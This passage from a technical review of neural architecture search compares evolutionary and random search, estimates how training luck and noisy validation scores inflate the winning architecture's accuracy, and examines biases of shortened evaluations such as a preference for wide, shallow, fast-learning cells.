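Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of different methods differed from each other by much more than any method differed from its own baseline. They suspected that the training recipes were responsible, so they trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space, a close relative of the NASNet space, on CIFAR-10 with ten different recipes. The plainest ran for 600 epochs without any special techniques. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 epochs, widened the network and added several techniques, such as blanking out a square of each training picture.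 Accuracy was over three percentage points higher with the most elaborate recipe than with the plainest, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

With the best training recipe, the best of the eight random architectures had an error of 1.85% (98.15% accuracy). AmoebaNet-A's error was 3.34%, but it had fewer filters and was trained with an older recipe, so these numbers alone don't show that the random architecture is better.

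The team also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with its standard training recipe. Their mean accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The distribution is lopsided. The worst architecture scored 96.18%, 0.85 points below the mean, and the best scored 97.56%, only 0.53 above it. In a normal distribution with this spread, the best of 214 would be about 0.64 points above the mean on average. The space seems to contain some clearly poor architectures but no outstanding ones.

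Even a bad choice of operations lowered accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues replaced the efficient convolutions of the DARTS space with plain ones, some as large as 11 × 11, and trained 56 random architectures from the modified space. Accuracy fell by 0.18 points. They conclude that accuracy comes mostly from the human-designed layout, in which cells repeat and connect in a fixed way.

### How much of the spread is luck

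Some of the spread in accuracy among the 214 architectures comes from the random seed used in training, which slightly changes the accuracy an architecture reaches. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures with two seeds each. Accuracy differed between seeds by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0. Tau was 0.48, so about 26% of pairs switched order when only the seed changed.

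These numbers are enough to estimate how much of the spread is real. Suppose training luck adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each accuracy. Two runs of the same architecture then differ on average by 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. Setting this equal to 0.13 gives σ ≈ 0.115. The share of the variance that reflects lasting differences between architectures is therefore

1 − 0.115² / 0.23² ≈ 0.75

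This share is also the expected correlation between the accuracies from two independent runs. For normally distributed values, a correlation r corresponds to a tau of (2/π) arcsin r, so the estimated share implies a tau of 0.54. The measured 0.48 is consistent with this, since a tau based on 32 architectures has a standard error of roughly 0.09.

The best of the 214 architectures leads the mean by 0.53 points. This lead is subject to selection inflation and should shrink by about a quarter, to 0.40 points, if the architecture is retrained. (Working backwards from the measured tau gives 0.36.) Some of the remaining lead may come from a good match with the particular test images.

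Yang and colleagues also tested a common form of proxy evaluation, which uses the ranking of shallow networks to choose deep ones. They trained another 32 architectures at two depths, with 8 cells and with 20. Some architectures moved by as many as 18 places, and tau between the two rankings was 0.54. They present this as evidence that depth changes the ranking. But changing only the seed disturbed the ranking at least as much, and the deeper networks also started from different random weights. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of depth from random variation in training.

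The calculation implies that, without random variation in training, the accuracies of architectures in the DARTS space would have a standard deviation of about 0.20 points. The DARTS method's gain on CIFAR-10 was about 0.3 points, so its search should typically find an architecture better than roughly nine in ten random ones. The search did find better networks, but the space left little room for further improvement.

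However, training eight random architectures in full and keeping the best is an easier way to get most of that gain. After correcting for luck, the expected lead is about 0.25 points (1.42 × 0.23 × 0.75, where 1.42 is the expected maximum of eight standard normal values). Random search is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than random sampling.

### Large evolutionary searches against random search

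Evolution has beaten random search in a large controlled experiment. Real and colleagues ran evolution, random search and the reinforcement learning method behind NASNet five times each on CIFAR-10. Every run evaluated 20,000 models, and all three methods used the same code to build, train and score the networks. The team tuned evolution and reinforcement learning beforehand and had decided in advance to exclude the tuning runs from the comparison.

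Evolution improved fastest and finished at about the same accuracy as reinforcement learning, with both ahead of random search. When the team enlarged the top models from each run and trained them for longer, the evolved ones still had higher test accuracy than those from random search and needed about the same amount of computation. The result is more impressive because the team compared evolution with the best of 20,000 random architectures, not with an average one as Yang and colleagues did. But they show the gap only in plots and do not state its size.

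The evolved networks also had more intermediate results in their cells feeding directly into the cell's output than random designs did, by three standard deviations on average. Real and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of these connections and found that accuracy rose with the number. This is some of the best evidence that the search found a real property of good networks, because luck in individual training runs would not produce a pattern that holds up in a separate experiment.

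Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, call this comparison thorough but object that its random search trained every candidate for the same amount of time, when it could have dropped weak ones early and tried many more. Their own version trains random architectures for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, gives those four times as much training and repeats the process up to 300 epochs. They tested it in the DARTS space, so their experiments do not show whether it would have matched evolution in the NASNet space. Real and colleagues acknowledge that random search might produce equally good models if it ran for a very long time.

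In the DARTS search space, the measured gain depended a good deal on the quality of the random baseline. The DARTS paper reported a CIFAR-10 error of 2.76% for its own method and 3.29% for random search, but its random search tried only 24 architectures. Li and Talwalkar tried over 700 in nine GPU-days by stopping weak candidates early, and reached 3.03%. A second version, in which all the random architectures shared one set of weights during the search, reached 2.85%. When they ran DARTS themselves, it scored 2.78%. Better random search therefore reduced the apparent advantage of DARTS from 0.53 percentage points to between 0.07 and 0.27.

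The 2.85% was a lucky result. Li and Talwalkar ran the whole procedure six times, and the other five runs were all worse, so the six averaged 2.92%. Few papers reported such repeats at the time. Li and Talwalkar examined twelve papers on new search methods from leading conferences. None released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, and most reported only the best architecture found.

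### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most precise comparison of evolution with random search uses NAS-Bench-201, a table of the trained accuracies of all 15,625 cells in a small search space. Researchers can look up an accuracy instead of training a network, so they can repeat a search hundreds of times. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for 500 runs of each method. Regularized evolution, the algorithm behind AmoebaNet, averaged 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and random search averaged 93.70%. The gap was wider on harder data, with 71.84% against 71.04% on CIFAR-100 and 45.54% against 44.57% on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

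Because there were so many runs, even the smallest of these gaps is about ten times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. But a user who runs each method only once could easily miss it. If results are roughly normally distributed, one run of evolution beats one run of random search about 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 73% of the time on the shrunken ImageNet.

Gandhi and colleagues also developed an evolutionary method, LESS, which uses shared weights to score candidates with very little compute. In one experiment on NAS-Bench-201, they replaced its evolutionary proposals with uniformly random ones. The best random proposal averaged 91.39% validation accuracy, against 90.66% for the best evolutionary one. But the search with random proposals returned worse architectures, at 89.01% against 90.04%, because the shared-weight scores often failed to identify the best candidate. Evolution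 helped here by making the final choice more reliable, not by finding better networks.

In the larger DARTS space, LESS did not reach the random baseline. Three searches on CIFAR-10, each about 43 minutes long, produced three networks with a mean accuracy of 96.84% at the end of training. The 214 random architectures of Yang and colleagues averaged 97.03%, apparently with the same training recipe. The LESS paper's main figure, 96.95%, is also lower, even though it uses each network's best test accuracy at any point in training. Three networks are too few to show that LESS is worse than random sampling, and the two teams' software may differ, but the results give no sign of a gain.

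Jeong and colleagues ran regularized evolution and random search once each on six tasks, in search spaces that a language model had written. Each had the lower error on three tasks, but evolution's margins were larger. On Spherical, which uses pictures projected onto a sphere, evolution's error was 38.71% and random search's was 43.96%. When the team repeated the whole procedure with ten seeds, including the design of the search space, the error on Spherical had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so single runs can't settle which method is better.

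Other recent papers also disagree. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, states that random search often matches or surpasses structured methods on a fixed budget. It explains this by comparing random search with grid search, which tries evenly spaced settings, so the explanation is weak evidence about evolution. *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) reports that evolution consistently beat random search on pathology images when it started from a deliberately varied population, though the paper calls random search a strong baseline. In *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), the searched network recognised emotions from images of eyes better than ten randomly sampled architectures and better than the top-scoring of a hundred.

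### Narrow and wide search spaces

Random architectures do well in the DARTS space but badly in einspace, a much wider space in which a grammar assembles networks from basic operations. Jeong and colleagues collected results for both spaces on AddNIST, a task in which a network adds three handwritten digits and chooses among 20 answers. Random sampling from einspace gives an error of 90%, little better than guessing. Random search over 1,000 architectures reduces the error to 33%, and evolution from scratch with the same budget reduces it to 16%. In the DARTS space, random search alone reaches 2.9%.

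Evolution does not always beat random search in einspace either. It won on three of the seven tasks in the collection and lost on four, once by only 0.01 points. Both methods, however, beat an average architecture by a large margin on nearly every task.

The training recipe also matters less when architectures differ this much. Jeong and colleagues took the first architecture that their language model proposed for each of six tasks and tuned only its recipe, with 160 trials. On CIFARTile, where a network has to count the different classes among four small pictures, the error fell from 70% to 57%. When the language model could change the architecture as well as the recipe, the same number of trials reduced the error to 11%. Changing both was better on five of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues' finding about recipes therefore applies to the DARTS space and similar ones, not to neural networks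 in general.

In these narrow spaces, a small lead over random architectures means that the search found little capability, since anyone could get most of the accuracy by sampling the space and using the training recipe. It also means that the search could gain little by exploiting the benchmark. The best of the 214 architectures beat the average by 0.53 points. Training luck probably explains about 0.13 points of that lead, which leaves about 0.40 for everything else, including any tendency to suit the CIFAR-10 pictures in particular. A long search could exceed this by finding an architecture better than the best of the 214, but the lopsided distribution suggests that it would not exceed it by much. In einspace, a better architecture can beat a random one by tens of points, and an exploit could add just as much.

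## How choosing the best of thousands of noisy scores misleads selection

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures, and training luck probably explained about 0.13 points of the best one's lead over the average. The AmoebaNet search chose from about 20,000 candidates, trained each for only 25 epochs and scored it on 5,000 images, so there were many more chances for luck to raise the top score. The numbers of images and candidates are enough to estimate roughly how much luck inflated that score.

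### The expected luck of the winner

Suppose a network classifies a fraction p of all pictures of some kind correctly. Its measured accuracy on n randomly drawn pictures then varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a briefly trained candidate has a true accuracy of 90%, its measured accuracy on 5,000 pictures has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/5,000) ≈ 0.0042, which is 0.42 percentage points or about 21 pictures.

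Now take k candidates that are all equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors. Let Z₁ to Zₖ be those errors, measured in standard errors, and let M be the largest of them. For any positive t,

exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ E[exp(tZ₁)] + … + E[exp(tZₖ)] = k · exp(t²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because no term in a sum of positive numbers exceeds the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. Setting t = √(2 ln k) minimises the right-hand side and gives E[M] ≤ √(2 ln k). The highest score among k equally accurate candidates should therefore exceed their true accuracy by at most √(2 ln k) standard errors on average.

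For 20,000 candidates this limit is 4.45, but the actual expectation is somewhat lower. The statistician Gunnar Blom found a closer approximation, which *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) uses to correct for this kind of luck:

E[M] ≈ Φ⁻¹((k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With k = 20,000 the result is 4.0, so the expected inflation is 4.0 × 0.42 ≈ 1.7 points. A network with a true accuracy of 90% would win the search with a score of about 91.7%, because it classified about 85 extra pictures correctly by chance.

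Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a search over 1,000 equally good candidates would still inflate the best score by about 1.4 points. Quadrupling the number of validation pictures halves the inflation, however many candidates there are.

### Shared pictures and unequal candidates

The errors would be independent if every candidate had its own 5,000 pictures, but all of them face the same ones. An unusually hard set of pictures lowers every score together and does not help any candidate to win. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, one can write each error as

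Zᵢ = √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Uᵢ

where C is common to all candidates and Uᵢ belongs to one of them. Only the second part affects who comes first, so the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), a result that *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) derives for normal errors. With ρ = 0.75 the factor is one half, and 1.7 points become about 0.85.

The correlation of 0.75 between networks' mistakes is an assumption, though networks trained on the same data do tend to fail on the same pictures. If two networks are each 90% accurate, this correlation means that exactly one of them is right on 4.5% of the pictures. That share would be 18% if their mistakes were unrelated.

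The simple formula can overestimate inflation, as a measurement on tabular data shows. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own program, which had searched at random among standard models for such data and reported the best test score it saw. The formula √(2 ln k) predicted an average inflation of 1.30 points. After up to 80 candidates, the best test score exceeded that of the model a separate validation set would have chosen by an average of 0.27 points. The two scores were identical on two thirds of the datasets, and the largest gap was 3.25 points. The average gap was smaller than predicted partly because the candidates shared test rows. The formula also compares the best score with that of an average model, whereas the validation set had already picked a good one.

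The calculation also assumed that all the candidates are equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for unequal ones, which they apply to language models that rewrite their own instructions. If true accuracies have standard deviation s and the errors that candidates do not share have standard deviation e, the expected inflation is

E[M] · e²/√(s² + e²)

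With s = 0, this is the earlier result. When the true differences are as large as the errors, the inflation falls from 4.0e to 2.8e, and the winner's true accuracy is also 2.8e above the average. Inflation is therefore worst when the candidates are equally good. An evolutionary search moves towards that case because selection removes the poor designs and leaves good, closely related ones.

Luck in training also adds noise to the scores, and for short training runs it may be a larger problem than sampling error. Real and colleagues put the noise in their network scores at about one percentage point, more than twice the sampling error above. Testing every network on the same validation images does not cancel training noise, because it varies from one training run to the next. Among 20,000 equally good candidates, this noise alone would inflate the best score by about four points.

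### Inflated scores and wrong choices

Measuring the winner again on a separate test set keeps the inflation out of the published accuracy, because luck on the validation images shouldn't carry over to new ones. But the researchers have already chosen the winner by then, and a candidate with a less lucky validation score may have been better.

The winning score can become more inflated without the choice getting worse. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured both effects while choosing among eight configurations of one language model. With a budget of 64 questions, they gave all eight configurations the same 64 or gave each its own eight. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points with shared questions and 18.9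 points with separate ones. The chosen configuration's true accuracy was 0.4 points below the best with shared questions and 2.5 points below with separate ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, separate questions raised the inflation from 1.8 to 8.2 points, but the choice was slightly better, with a loss of 0.3 points instead of 0.4. Each configuration also answered eight times as many questions when they were shared, so correlation between the scores' errors explains only part of the difference in inflation.

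Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing on a noisy score, even when the search can consider every network. They used NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for all 423,624 networks in a small search space, each trained three times on CIFAR-10. They drew one of the three validation scores for each network and picked the network with the highest. In one such draw, the winner had 95.15% validation accuracy and 94.08% test accuracy, while the best network in the table had 94.32% test accuracy, so choosing by a noisy score lost 0.24 points. Part of the winner's drop from 95.15% to 94.08% may come from a difference in difficulty between the validation and test images rather than from inflation of the winning score.

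Over 100 draws, the winners' test accuracy averaged 94.18%, which reduces the typical loss to 0.14 points. Even this is probably too high, because the 94.32% is the best of 423,624 test results and must be partly due to luck. Regularized evolution averaged 93.97% on the test after 2,000 networks, and random search averaged 93.66%. In this space, evolution gained about twice as much over random search as an exhaustive search lost by choosing the wrong network.

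### A stronger optimiser that overfitted for a time

If validation scores are partly luck, an algorithm that is better at raising them should also favor architectures with luckier scores. Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) saw signs of this in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, which compared two evolutionary algorithms with random search and a simple local search. The local search starts from a random architecture and goes through its parts in random order, trying every option for each part and keeping the best. It then starts again from another random architecture.

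The team ran each algorithm 30 times on MacroNAS-C100, a table of 208,537 architectures with their accuracies on CIFAR-100. Each architecture has 14 positions, each filled with one of two convolutional blocks or left empty. The algorithms had to find the best trade-offs between accuracy and computation, so the team scored them by hypervolume, the area those trade-offs cover when each network is plotted by its accuracy and its reduction in computation.

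On validation accuracy, the evolutionary algorithm MO-GOMEA did best and local search came second until about 700 evaluations. After that, the differences between local search and the two evolutionary algorithms were not significant. The team then recalculated the hypervolume using the test accuracies of the networks that each algorithm had kept. On this measure, the evolutionary algorithms lost their lead to local search between 100 and 18,000 evaluations, and did not differ significantly from it at 100,000.

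Den Ottelander and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, because the evolutionary algorithms searched more effectively and so adapted more closely to the validation images. The way the team built the table supports this explanation. All the architectures took their weights from one large shared network, and the team used the same weights to measure validation and test accuracy. A lucky training run would therefore have helped on both sets, which leaves the choice of images as the main source of any difference. However, the effect was a small gap between the medians of 30 runs.

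The size of the table may explain why the reversal was temporary. By 100,000 evaluations, 21 of MO-GOMEA's 30 runs had found every one of the best trade-offs on the validation set. Algorithms that find the same networks get the same test result, however efficiently they search. The team also tried a space of about 104 billion architectures, where no algorithm could come close to finding everything. In that space, the most accurate networks that MO-GOMEA found lost some of their advantage on the test set, and after 2,500 evaluations the evolutionary algorithms and local search did not differ significantly. With only six runs per algorithm, this comparison could have missed a modest difference.

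Guided search still helped despite overfitting. Random search was clearly the worst method on MacroNAS-C100, even when judged by test accuracy, partly because it rarely samples networks that need little computation.

### Ageing as a defence against lucky training

With ageing, a design survives only if its copies keep scoring well, which Real and colleagues believe protects evolution from training luck. But exact copies are rare. A model that stays at the top of the population throughout its life has about 22 children, and only 5% of mutations deliberately leave the design unchanged, so it produces about one exact copy before it is removed. It perhaps produces two, since replacing an operation at random can pick the same operation again. Most retesting must therefore happen through children that differ from the parent in one operation or connection, which is a reasonable check if such small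 changes rarely alter accuracy much.

In the team's toy test, which scored strings of digits by their share of zeros, ageing helped only with the longer strings. The noise in the scores had a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each search had 10,000 evaluations. The team tuned evolution with and without ageing separately for each string length and averaged 100 simulations for every setting. The size of the noise relative to each improvement would explain the result. One more zero raises the score of a ten-digit string by ten points, so noise hardly ever hides the improvement. In a 100-digit string, the gain is one point, equal to the noise's standard deviation, and in longer strings it is smaller still.

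Real and colleagues call the result "circumstantial evidence". The simulation adds new noise at each evaluation, which models training luck reasonably well but not a fixed validation set. Their experiments with real networks are more direct evidence that ageing helps, although they do not isolate why. In the two contexts with larger search spaces, every run with ageing beat every run without it.

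### Scoring each candidate more than once

A more obvious defence is to train each candidate several times and average the scores, but this leaves room for fewer candidates. Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022) tested whether the trade-off is worth making in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*. They searched for networks that outline organs in medical scans, using 30 scans of the prostate and 100 of the heart. With so little data, the scores depended heavily on luck. Among the top 20% of prostate networks, the rankings from two random seeds had a correlation below 0.1, so a second training run would have put them in an almost unrelated order.

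The team compared three ways of scoring. In the first, they trained a network once and tested it on one validation set. In the second, they used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and training the network five times, each time keeping a different part for validation. In the third, they did this for three different divisions of the data, for 15 training runs. Afterwards, they retrained the best architectures with new seeds and new divisions of the data to score them independently.

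The table gives their results on the prostate scans for SAGOMEA, an evolutionary algorithm that predicts some of the scores with a model that takes little compute to run. A score of 1 means the network's outline matches the expert's perfectly.

| Training runs per candidate | Score in the search, 3,000 runs in total | Independent score, 3,000 runs in total | Independent score, 375 runs in total |
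|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
| 15 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.689 |

With one run per candidate, the search score was 0.058 too high, although an easy validation set may explain some of that. With five runs, the excess fell to 0.006. The networks themselves improved much less, from 0.719 to 0.722. This improvement was statistically significant for SAGOMEA on both datasets at the largest budget, but not for the other search methods. When the total budget was only 375 runs, using 15 per candidate limited the search to 25 candidates, and it found clearly worse networks.

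Dushatskiy and colleagues also took two networks whose independent scores differed by about 0.01 and compared them 30 times with each method. A single training run put the better network first in 57% of comparisons, five runs in 70%, and 15 runs in 97%. A search that trains each candidate once therefore does little better than chance when choosing between two good networks this close in score. It can still make progress because it makes thousands of such choices and many candidates differ by more than this.

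### How often tuning goes too far

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often luck leads a search to discard a better choice. They studied the automatic tuning of hyperparameters. As a search proceeds, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far is called the incumbent. Let λ₁*, …, λₜ* be the successive incumbents up to step t and test(λ) the true error of a configuration, which the studies estimated on separate test data. Overtuning is then

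otₜ = test(λₜ*) − min test(λₛ*), with the minimum taken over all steps s up to t

It is zero if the current incumbent is at least as good as every earlier one. To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that any incumbent had achieved over the first configuration:

relative overtuning = otₜ / (test(λ₁*) − min test(λₛ*))

Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%, a later incumbent 15% and the final one 16%. The overtuning is one point, and the relative overtuning is 0.2, because the search lost one of the five points it had gained. A relative value above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first. They define selection inflation separately, as the difference between the incumbent's true error and its validation error. It can be large without any overtuning if all the scores are too optimistic but the best configuration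 is still chosen.

They applied the definition to seven published collections of tuning results covering several learning algorithms, datasets and performance measures. All the searches were random or could be simulated as random from a fixed grid. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, the search ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one it tried.

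These shares exclude the about 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test result by more than 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement would have made the relative value meaningless. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began, so the share among all searches may not be 10%.

In two of the collections, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and over 15% ended worse than they started. FCNet, which varies the structure of small neural networks as well as their training settings, had almost no overtuning. This result is mildly reassuring for architecture search, but the collections with the most overtuning included many small datasets, and none of the seven collections used evolution.

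Schneider and colleagues tested several remedies on one of the collections, which covers ten classification datasets under systematically varied conditions. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single validation set, and having 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced them by 47%. Both also made overtuning milder where it occurred. Two versions of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict good configurations, made overtuning slightly more likely than random search did but reduced its size by about a quarter. Stopping the search early reduced its size by a similar proportion, though cross-validation had already made overtuning mild in that test.

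They also examined reshuffling, which draws a new division into training and validation data for each configuration, so no configuration can benefit from the same lucky division throughout the search. Across all conditions, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. But with a single validation set and a score based on how well the classifier ranks examples, it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and led to better final choices. They discuss but don't test other remedies, such as keeping extra data for the final choice. An earlier study had found that this can make the result worse because the search has less data.

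## What short and simplified evaluations favour

Scoring a candidate several times reduces the effect of luck but not the bias of a shortened evaluation, which favours the same kinds of network every time. Researchers accept this bias because training every candidate in full would take too long. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning*, estimate that training one network for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 hours on a single GPU. At that rate, 1,000 candidates take about 700 GPU-days. An AmoebaNet run trained 20,000 candidates for 25 epochs each in one week. Training them for 600 epochs each would have taken about five and a half months on the same GPUs, even without enlarging the networks.

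Most searches therefore use shortcuts: fewer epochs, smaller networks, shared weights or predicted accuracy. Others use training-free scores, which need only a few calculations on a network with random weights.

### Fewer epochs and smaller networks

*Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of how such savings affect the ranking of architectures, done before running NSGANetV1, a later version of the NSGANET search. The researchers trained 100 random architectures from their search space both at full scale and in reduced versions, then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

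Removing layers or epochs saved a lot of time but lowered the correlation. Removing channels saved little time, so Lu and colleagues kept all 36 channels and cut the network to 14 layers and the training to 36 epochs, compared with 600 epochs for the final networks. They show the correlations only in plots. Their 100 architectures included weak ones, which are easy to rank last, so the correlation among the leading candidates was probably lower.

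A search can correct some of these errors by retraining its best candidates. Lu and colleagues report that the NASNet team retrained its top 250 networks for 300 epochs each, which would take a single GPU more than a year. NASNet-A, the best network after retraining, had ranked only 70th in the search. Luck may explain part of its rise, and retraining cannot help a slow-learning network that never reached the top 250.

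A made-up example shows how a short budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network's accuracy after t epochs is

A − 60 · exp(−t/τ)

percent, where A is its final accuracy and τ sets how slowly it learns. One network has A = 95 and τ = 8, and another has A = 96 and τ = 12. After 25 epochs the first has reached 92.4% and the second only 88.5%. The second overtakes it after about 47 epochs and finishes a point ahead. A search that stops at 25 epochs will pick the first network however often it repeats the test.

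### Wide and shallow cells

Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, looked for signs of this in cells that well-known searches had found. They compared the cells' wiring and ignored the operations. A cell's depth is the number of connections on the longest path from its inputs to its output. Its width is the sum of what its intermediate results contribute, where each result has two inputs and c channels. A result adds c to the width if both inputs come from outside the cell, c/2 if one does, and nothing if neither does.

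A cell with five intermediate results, like those of NASNet and AmoebaNet, has a maximum width of 5c and a minimum depth of 2. NASNet's normal cell reaches both limits, and so does the normal cell of ENAS, a reinforcement learning search with shared weights. The DARTS cell has four intermediate results, a width of 3.5c out of a possible 4c, and a depth of 3. Shu and colleagues conclude that popular searches tend to find the widest and shallowest cells available.

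AmoebaNet, the evolved network, fits this description less well. Its normal cell is 4c wide and 4 deep. If connections are drawn at random, about 11% of cells with five intermediate results are at least 4c wide, and only 0.2% reach 5c. Shu and colleagues made 13 randomly rewired variants of the AmoebaNet cell. None was wider than the original, but five were shallower.

To test whether this wiring speeds up learning, they made variants of several cells, keeping the operations but redrawing the source of each connection. They stacked 20 copies of each cell into a network and trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original cells generally learned faster and more steadily than their variants, and the wider and shallower variants learned faster than the others. At ten times the usual learning rate, one variant of the DARTS cell failed to learn, while the original trained well. At a tenth of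 the usual rate, the differences were small.

When the team instead kept the wiring and chose the operations at random, all the variants learned at nearly the same speed as the originals. The choice of operations therefore had little effect on learning speed, although it changed the number of weights by up to about 30%.

Shu and colleagues explain the effect with a known bound for gradient descent on random batches of data:

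E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2(f(w₀) − f\*)/H + Lσ² · Σγₖ²/H

The left side is the expected squared size of the gradient, which approaches zero as training settles. On the right, f(w₀) is the initial loss, f\* is the lowest possible loss, γₖ is the learning rate at step k, and H is the sum of the learning rates. L measures how abruptly the gradient can change, and σ² measures how much it varies between batches. Smaller values of L and σ² allow faster and steadier training. In the team's plots, the wide cells had smoother losses and less variable gradients.

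A calculation for simplified cells also suggests that narrow cells may be harder to train. In the widest cell, every step multiplies the same input by its own matrix. In the narrowest, the steps form a chain, and the bound on L for step i grows by a factor of λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λᵢ₋₁, where λⱼ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in step j. If each λ is 1.5, the bound for the fifth step is about five times as large. This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that narrow cells are harder to train.

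### Final accuracy of the fast learners

Faster learning did not reliably lead to higher final accuracy. After full training on CIFAR-10, the searched cells were more accurate than most of their rewired variants, but less accurate than some. Among the ENAS variants, Shu and colleagues single out one that was only 2c wide and 6 deep, nearly the opposite of the cell the search had chosen.

None of AmoebaNet's 13 variants beat it. If its wiring were no better than random wiring, it would still come first among the 14 about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that evolution found wiring with a lasting advantage.

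Shu and colleagues also rewired five searched architectures to make both cells in each as wide and shallow as possible. One of the five, SNAS, is related to DARTS. The table gives the width and depth of each original normal cell and the test error in percent before and after rewiring. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Architecture | Width and depth | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
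|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 5c, 2 | 2.65 → 2.80 | 17.06 → 16.86 | 31.88 → 32.05 |
| AmoebaNet | 4c, 4 | 2.76 → 2.91 | 17.55 → 17.28 | 32.22 → 33.16 |
| ENAS | 5c, 2 | 2.64 → 2.76 | 16.67 → 16.04 | 30.68 → 31.36 |
| DARTS | 3.5c, 3 | 2.67 → 2.73 | 16.41 → 16.15 | 30.58 → 31.33 |
| SNAS | 4c, 2 | 2.88 → 2.69 | 17.78 → 17.20 | 32.40 → 32.61 |

Rewiring lowered the error of all five networks on CIFAR-100 and raised it for all five on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about as large as the usual difference between two training runs of the same network. Whether a preference for wide, shallow cells helps or hurts therefore depends on the dataset.

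Real and colleagues found that accuracy rises when more intermediate results feed directly into a cell's output. Wide cells tend to have more of these direct connections, so their faster learning could explain some of the rise if Real and colleagues trained their comparison models only briefly.

Selection for fast learning is the closest that large architecture searches come to the exploits of evolved creatures. Sims's creatures gained speed in a ten-second test by falling over, and a network can similarly do well in a short evaluation by learning quickly for a few epochs, even if it then stalls. Any lead that disappears after full training is an exploit as defined here, because the experimenter would have preferred to evaluate the networks after full training.

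Shu and colleagues showed that the chosen cells learn fast, but they did not repeat any search with longer training to see whether it would choose different cells, so the evidence that short training favours fast learners is incomplete. The harm also seems small, since the chosen cells still matched or beat most of their variants. Fast learning is also useful in itself to anyone who often retrains a network.

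### Networks that reproduce sooner

A network can also finish training early because each epoch takes less time. This doesn't improve its score after 25 epochs, but Real and colleagues suggested that it may have let fast networks reproduce sooner in the AmoebaNet search.

The size of the experiment makes the idea plausible. With 450 GPUs, about 450 other candidates finished while an average candidate trained, enough to replace the population of 100 four and a half times. A candidate that trained in 20% less time would enter after about 360 others and compete with an earlier, probably weaker population. In a run of 20,000 models, a line of average networks could have at most about 44 generations, and a line of these faster networks about 55.

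The published results do not show whether this happened. The evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning, but about as much as the best from random search, where nothing reproduces. Selection for accuracy may have favoured larger networks and offset selection for speed, or neither may have had much effect. One could test this with a generational algorithm, which waits for all candidates to finish before any reproduce. Real and colleagues used only the asynchronous kind, because waiting leaves machines idle.

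Fast training is sometimes the goal. People extended AmoebaNet's evolution by hand and tuned the result for training speed. The resulting network, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

### Skip connections in a shared network

The clearest failure of a cheap evaluation comes from DARTS. Every connection in its shared network computes a weighted mixture of the permitted operations:

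output = Σ pₒ · o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

Here o(x) is the result of operation o on input x, and αₒ is a number that the search adjusts. The shares pₒ add up to 1, so one share can rise only if others fall. DARTS fits the network's ordinary weights to the training data and the α values to the validation data. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch.

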